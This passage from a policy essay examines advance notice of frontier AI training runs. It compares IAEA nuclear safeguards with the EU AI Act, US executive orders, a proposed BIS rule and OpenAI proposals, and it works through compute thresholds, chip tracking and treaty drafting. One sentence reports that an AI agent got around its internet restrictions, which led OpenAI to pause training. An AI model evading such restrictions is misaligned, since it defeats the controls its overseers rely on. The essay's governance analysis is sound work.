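The EU counts compute over the model's whole life, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting training into stages. The drawback is that a model can cross the threshold late. If a developer plans to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP and decides after release to add a long period of reinforcement learning, the Commission may not hear of the model until people are already using it.

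Under the guidelines, a notice should give in particular the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and the method of estimation. The start date and the location of the hardware are not among the listed items. A developer that wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk should add its actual or forecast test results, and the Commission strongly advises it to describe the model's design and training data too. The Commission may therefore learn more about a model when its developer disputes the classification.

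If a developer sends nothing, the Commission can still designate the model once it learns that the model exists. As with an undeclared nuclear plant, this depends on someone finding it.

### Voluntary access before release

The United States replaced its mandatory reports with a voluntary approach. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, called for a framework in which developers could ask the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". They could then give officials access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to other trusted partners, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

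Those 30 days are counted back from the release, so they give officials no warning of training. If the company in the example planned to release its model to partners on 1 March 2028, officials would get access on 31 January at the earliest, two months after training ended and eleven months after the decision. A company might consult the government sooner about the model's status, but it could choose not to.

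The order also expressly creates no mandatory licence or preclearance, even for development. But Dean W. Ball, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, warned that classified testing under the order might become a licensing system in practice, and preferred a civilian agency working mostly in the open. The same concern would apply to advance notice of training if companies came to feel they had to wait for an answer before starting. It would apply less to the BIS proposal, which would let a company start without an answer.

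OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026, the subject of thezvi's post, proposed that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models. Evaluation would be mandatory, but the centre could not approve or block a release. The centre would need a model to test, so the government would not learn about planned training runs through these evaluations alone.

In September OpenAI went further and asked Congress for binding national rules. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for requirements based on what models can do. The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* lists testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reports, but not notice of planned training. A rule based on capabilities could still require such notice, but only if developers had to forecast a model's abilities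 before training.

### Safety cases and capability limits

Later in September, OpenAI set out how a developer should make a safety case for training a new model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the work is safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI had just paused training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the approach would be enough but thought that fully implementing it would be a great improvement.

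A safety case requires more of a developer than notice does, because the developer has to justify the run as well as announce it. Who receives the safety case matters just as much. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews could stop a dangerous project, but they do not give a government or a rival company early knowledge of it.

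An outside body may eventually take on part of this role. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a joint standards organisation by early 2027, according to thezvi. The companies had yet to write the rules that would determine whether it would be told about training runs in advance.

By 1 December 2026 OpenAI had also proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to pass a set limit. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

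OpenAI wants to base the limits on perplexity, together with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text. A score of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Developers can often forecast a large run's score from smaller runs. If the rule counted a forecast as being "about to pass" the limit, a company could therefore have to present its proof before starting the large run.

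The measure has weaknesses that would affect the timing. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much more capable after its first stage of training without any sign of this in its perplexity. The scores OpenAI has published also come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. Compute is a cruder measure, but records of hardware and running time offer some check on it.

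Companies plan the start of large runs in advance. Anthropic itself disclosed that it had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and said it had done so independently of any security incident. A company can delay a run only if it already has a start date, or something close to one, which is the information that advance notice would require.

The table compares the three official reporting texts with the voluntary order and OpenAI's two schemes.

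| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Lead time before training | Recipient | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order 14110 (2023) | Planned or ongoing training | No fixed period | US Commerce Department | Mandatory; rescinded January 2025 |
| Proposed BIS rule (2024) | Run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | About three to six months if planned well ahead; possibly none after a quick decision | BIS | Not final in November 2024; underlying order rescinded |
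| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or developer knows that it will | No fixed period; notice due within two weeks of the trigger | European Commission | Binding |
| US order 14409 (2026) | Planned release to trusted partners | None; access for up to 30 days before that release | US government | Voluntary |
| OpenAI's safety reviews (2026) | Move to the next stage of development or use | No outside notice | OpenAI's internal safety bodies | Company policy |
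| OpenAI's capability limits (2026) | Model about to pass a set limit | Not specified | Not specified | Proposal |

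## How notice at the decision stage would work for AI training

An AI rule could copy the staged deadlines of Code 3.1, but it would need to define when a developer commits compute. A company may plan a data centre years before it trains a particular model there, or it may assign machines it already owns to a training run a few days before the run starts.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) compares the two fields, but its lessons for AI are mostly about inspecting chips. Matching the steps of an AI project to those in Code 3.1 is therefore an inference, and some of the steps match only loosely.

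### Six steps from the building site to the finished model

Suppose the company that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations from 1 September to 30 November 2027 does so in its own new data centre. The dates of the first three steps are invented.

| Step | Nearest nuclear step | Date in the example | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build the data centre | Decision to build a plant | 1 September 2025 | Board approval, land purchase, permits, satellite images |
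| Chip order | Contract for the plant's main equipment | 1 July 2026 | Contract, the seller's records, serial numbers on delivery |
| Grid connection | Finished plant, before material arrives | 1 February 2027 | Utility records, substation, cooling equipment |
| Allocation of a cluster to the run | No close match | 1 May 2027 | Schedules, budgets, cloud contracts |
| Start of training | First nuclear material arrives | 1 September 2027 | Power use, network traffic, chip logs |
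| Crossing of a threshold | Stock passes one effective kilogram | 5 September (10^25) or 16 October (10^26) | Records of chip-hours, repeated samples of the work |

A rule that called for notice "before compute is committed" could mean before any of the first four steps, so in the example the notice could be due two years before training or only four months before.

The company decided to train this model on 1 March 2027, after the first three steps. When a state decides to build a reactor, it also settles most of what the reactor will do, but a company can build a data centre before choosing which models to train there.

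Notice of data centre construction gives the longest warning. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, uses satellite images and local permits to date the start of construction from the first visible land clearing or building work. Inspectors could do the same and compare the images with the plans the company had submitted. But a site is not necessarily devoted to one training run, as Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) points out, and the owner may also use it to run finished models for customers. A regulator would therefore learn how much compute was planned and where, but not how it would be used.

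A chip order leaves records with both the buyer and the seller. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes roughly half a year, so notice given at the time of the order would come well before the chips could run. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, consider it feasible to track new chips from the factory to the data centre because so few companies make the essential parts. For example, only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Seven of the eight treaty proposals they compare include a registry of chip locations, and four require an authority's approval before training.

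The grid connection is a poor trigger for a notice deadline because some large sites first generate their own electricity from gas and rely more on the grid later. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* predicts that OpenAI's Stargate site will do this. A company could then train a model before the deadline arrived. A rule based on the first supply of power from any source would avoid this problem.

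Allocating a cluster is the first step that concerns a particular model, but most of the evidence is inside the company. If the company rents its hardware, the provider has records too. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that large cloud companies verify their biggest customers' identities and intended uses, and keep logs of what they use. But rental can leave little time for notice. Google Cloud accepts some reservations between six hours and three days ahead, according to Epoch AI, although these cover far fewer chips than a leading developer uses.

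### Training time and notice time

Assume that a cluster has 100,000 chips, that each can perform 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100), and that training uses 40 per cent of this capacity. The whole cluster works on one run. Its effective speed is then:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

It reaches 10^25 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days, and 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

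In September 2024 this would have matched the world's largest AI data centre. By May 2026 the largest had the computing power of about 760,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, which found that the record was doubling every seven months. The table applies the same assumptions to that site and to one with 10,000 chips.

| Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | FLOP in two weeks | FLOP in 180 days |
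|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 4.8 × 10^24 | 6.2 × 10^25 |
| 100,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 4.8 × 10^25 | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| 760,000 | 9 hours | 3.8 days | 3.7 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^27 |

Notice due two weeks after a run crosses a threshold would therefore come too late to affect most of these runs. By then, the 100,000-chip cluster could have performed almost another five times the European threshold of 10^25 operations. If notice were due two weeks before training began, a regulator could record the run and ask a few questions, but would have little time to examine the answers. The US rule proposed in 2024 would have given companies 30 days just to reply to questions.

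A notice period of 180 days would be too long. It is more than six times the length of the 29-day run, and the developer might well change the planned model while waiting. Where the hardware already exists, the rule would force companies to fix their plans half a year ahead or file notices for runs they might never start.

Six months is more reasonable for a building. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) found that large American sites took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the largest sites took less than two years to go from empty land to first operation. Notice given at the decision to build would usually arrive at least a year before the site reached full size, a lead time many times longer than the training run.

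Construction can be much quicker, though. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, so a deadline of 180 days before the machines started would have fallen about two months before construction began. This supports using the decision to build as the trigger for notice, with the fixed number of days only as a backstop.

### What early notice would gain

Staged disclosure is the most useful part of the nuclear approach. Like the governments that objected to the new deadline in 1992, AI developers may not know the details when they first give notice, because they may still be choosing the model's size or training data. But they will know where the hardware is and roughly how much of it they have set aside.

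In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a similar progression. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs. As the risks grew, they would also have to submit a risk assessment before training, and regulators might eventually approve individual runs. He thinks the extra burden would be small because companies already plan and review such expensive projects internally. That is plausible for a brief notification but less so for approval, which could delay a run while competitors continued.

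Early notice also comes before the developer has spent most of the money. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If the owner writes off that hardware over five years, each idle day costs about $16 million. The loss would be smaller in practice because the machines could usually do other work during a delay. Even so, a regulator that objected the day before training would face strong pressure to back down.

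Changes are cheaper at the planning stage, when a regulator could ask for independent power meters, a secure room where inspectors can read records, or better protection against theft of the finished model. These are comparable to the openings that designers left in the walls of the spent-fuel plant. The comparison is an inference, and nobody has yet shown how much money a data centre would save by making such changes early.

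A third benefit is that failing to give notice becomes a violation in itself. Suppose a regulator discovers that a company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sent no notice. The regulator would have to prove the size of the run and the company's duty to report it, but not that the model was dangerous or that the company had bad intentions. The IAEA Board found Syria in non-compliance over an undeclared reactor on much the same basis. Belfield goes further and argues that governments should halt unreported runs.

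According to Baker, even a false notice can help because a detailed lie is easier to disprove than a vague one. A company that declared 10,000 chips and a 29-day run of 10^25 FLOP would have trouble explaining a power bill for ten times as many chips, but the same bill would not contradict a company that declared only that it was "training a model".

Early notice depends on someone being able to find unreported runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that none of the existing regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to verify that developers have disclosed the relevant runs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a partial check in which secure devices attached to the chips would record training, and inspectors would confirm that every published model came from a recorded run. A published model without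 a record would be evidence of a breach, much like a reactor building missing from the IAEA's list. The method would not catch a model that its developer trained at an unmonitored site and kept private.

### How a training run differs from a reactor

AI hardware can change purpose quickly. Operators can use the same data centre to experiment on, train and deploy AI models, so a cluster used to serve customers this week could be used for a large training run next week. Nuclear plants can also change purpose to some extent. Iran changed the declared purpose of Fordow twice within two years, and centrifuges that make reactor fuel can be rearranged to make weapons material. But an enrichment plant cannot become a reactor, and the IAEA usually has months or years to follow a change.

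Notice of the building alone is therefore not enough. A better rule would attach a standing declaration to the hardware and require an update for each large training run. The declaration would list the site, the chips and the power supply, and the owner would keep it current whether or not it planned any training. Each update would be short, since the regulator would already have the other details. Belfield supports reports on both large data centres and frontier training runs. Combining them in this way is an inference from how the IAEA handles a plant and its later modifications.

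Inspectors would still need to know whether a declared cluster was doing what its owner claimed. Nuclear inspectors can weigh a container or test a sample, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable physical measurement that would reveal harmful results in advance. This is a serious problem for a treaty on what models may do, but it matters less for notice, which concerns how much compute a developer uses and where.

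*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a site could account for its compute. The operator keeps a register of the work its chips have done, and a verifier checks the register, for instance by rerunning part of the work. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

With the assumptions used above, 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in 30 days. If the verifier confirms 95 per cent of them, 3.6 million are unconfirmed, which is too few for a hidden run of that size. After two such months, the unconfirmed total is 7.2 million, which is enough. Inspectors would have to add up unconfirmed chip-hours over time and across sites, just as the IAEA has to watch for small amounts of missing material adding up.

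Scher and Thiergart warn that repeating the work requires a data centre that both sides trust, and that many of the methods they describe still need years of development. Until then, inspectors would depend more on access to the site and on what employees tell them.

Intentions leave little evidence. A few executives can agree on a training run in a conversation, and the company can later claim it was only considering the idea. A regulator would then have the same doubts about dates that the IAEA had over Fordow.

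A rule can reduce the problem if it relies on acts that leave records, such as approving a budget or reserving a cluster, and also sets a fixed deadline before training starts. Scher and Thiergart also expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for many kinds of claims. An engineer who has prepared a run for months will often know its intended size and when the company approved it. The company could restrict this knowledge to a small team, but that would be harder for a project that uses tens of thousands of chips.

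Plans also change during a run. Developers may stop early because the results are poor, or add a long period of reinforcement learning because the results are good. They could report such changes as they make them, as states do under Code 3.1. A company that had announced 8 × 10^25 operations and then decided to use 1.2 × 10^26 would report the increase before passing the original figure. To keep this manageable, the rule could exempt changes below, say, 25 per cent unless they took the model over a threshold. The company would need to count its compute closely, which developers near the European threshold already have to do.

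Splitting a run across several sites is a harder problem. Twenty sites with 5,000 chips each could in principle replace the 100,000-chip cluster if the connections between them were fast enough. Each site would need about 5 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellite detection reliable only above about 10 megawatts, so inspectors might miss all twenty.

Part of the answer is to count compute for each model, wherever the developer does the work, as the EU does. Scher and Thiergart also recommend tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centres. They suggest limiting the speed of connections out of small groups of chips, so that the chips could still be used to answer users' questions but would be inefficient for distributed training.

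These measures would still leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are matched to the companies that own them. After allowing for chips in China and those of smaller known owners, they conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Anyone who could gather or connect 100,000 of these could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month. Looking for buildings would not solve the problem either, since Epoch's database covered an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute in September 2026.

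Efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. The amount of uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall much from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. If the compute needed halved every year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in 2027 would take 6.25 × 10^24 in 2031, and its developer would no longer have to report it even under the European threshold of 10^25.

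Regulators could lower the threshold on a fixed schedule, but this would bring in more companies and smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten find that as thresholds fall, the search for hidden hardware would break down first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known sites would remain possible for longer. The limit already appears close, because in the table a 10,000-chip site, about the smallest that satellites reliably detect, can reach 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Early notice may therefore work for the largest projects for some years, but not as a lasting way to control a given capability.

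Finally, most AI developers are companies, whereas the IAEA deals with states. This makes a national rule easier, because a government can fine a company and does not have to persuade each company to accept a new deadline by letter. Belfield would also make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance, which would give companies a direct reason to report.

An international rule would need both levels. As Baker notes, states already require nuclear operators to report to them so that they can report to the IAEA. They could do the same with AI developers. But a government may support its leading company's wish for secrecy or be running the project itself. Companies would also resent rules that did not bind foreign competitors. In the nuclear case, the nuclear-weapon states eased a similar complaint by accepting inspections at their own commercial plants. The United States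 and China would probably have to accept the rule from the start, because most of the training runs that other governments would want to know about take place there or belong to their companies.

Diplomacy may also be too slow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) raises this concern about international AI institutions generally. Only ten states accepted the new Code 3.1 in its first eighteen months. If the size of the largest AI data centre keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about sixfold over eighteen months. Baker sees some value in starting with an incomplete system, since all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. Governments could begin with national rules that use the same form and definitions, then exchange the notices later.

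### Drafting the rule

Belfield and Baker argue for notice and verification in general. The specific clauses suggested here are inferences from the nuclear cases, and the numbers are only illustrations.

The rule should define the decision and specify what counts as evidence of its date. It could date the decision to the earliest of three events: someone with authority approves the budget for the training run, the developer reserves hardware for it, or a cloud provider accepts the order. The developer would have to keep dated records of all three. Notice would be due immediately after the decision, and no later than 30 days before training starts.

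In the example, the budget approval makes the notice due on 1 March 2027. If the company hid that approval, the reservation would still make the notice due on 1 May. If a regulator had none of these records but found training under way on 1 September, it could say that the notice had been overdue since at least 2 August. This fixed date would serve the same purpose as the questionnaire that Code 3.1 requires 180 days before construction.

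The definition of "training run" should be equally firm and cover every stage that contributes to the same model, including later reinforcement learning, so that a company could not split one project into two reports below the threshold. For buildings, the rule could use Epoch's test of the first visible land clearing or construction, which would avoid the doubt that Code 3.1 leaves about site clearing. Low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, though clouds can hide the ground, so inspectors could often date the work to within a week or so.

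The duty to report should be set out where one party cannot revoke it alone, as Iran tried to do in 2007 and a new American president did in 2025. In national law, a statute is safer than an executive order, although a later legislature can still repeal it. The main text of an international agreement should include the duty, a definition of the decision that triggers it and a ban on unilateral suspension.

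The threshold has to change as training becomes more efficient. Negotiators could put it in a technical annex that the parties review every year, with the last agreed figure remaining in force until they agree on a new one. Baker recommends flexible powers for a similar reason. The original nuclear safeguards relied on assumptions that later failed, and correcting the safeguards required a new agreement with each state.

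A valid notice also needs minimum contents, so that nobody can declare a site without its exact location, as Iran did with the Isfahan enrichment plant. For a training run, the notice should give at least the address of every site, the number and type of chips, the planned compute, the expected start and end dates, and the name of someone who can answer questions. An incomplete notice should not count as meeting the deadline, or a developer could send one line on time and withhold the rest indefinitely.

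None of these facts reveals the model's design or training data. The planned dates and compute could still help a competitor, so the recipient should limit access to named officials and record who has read each file. Inspectors could examine more sensitive documents at the company's office. Unlike the Fordow pages, these documents would have to stay there. Where possible, technical checks should avoid exposing secrets. Belfield describes one method that sends random challenges to individual chips and reveals only whether each is busy.

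The location of a large data centre is less secret than that of a nuclear plant in a mountain. Epoch already publishes estimates of the power, computing capacity and construction dates of many sites. A government developing military AI would be more concerned about disclosing locations, but Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

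The agreement should also provide for war and other emergencies, which Iran says its safeguards agreement does not cover. According to Baker, START I, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, explicitly allowed either side to suspend nearly all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces in a crisis. The treaty set no limit on how long the suspension could last. Omitting a limit would be risky in an AI agreement, because a developer could complete a large training run in a month.

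A narrower clause could allow a party to postpone visits to a threatened or damaged site for 30 days, with further delays only if the other side or a neutral body agreed. Written reports would continue, and if the site was unsafe, officials could show the records elsewhere, as the IAEA proposed in Tehran. After an attack, the owner would have to list the serial number and location of each surviving chip. Chips are easier to move than an enrichment plant, so without such a list a company or government could report a data centre as destroyed and use its hardware elsewhere.
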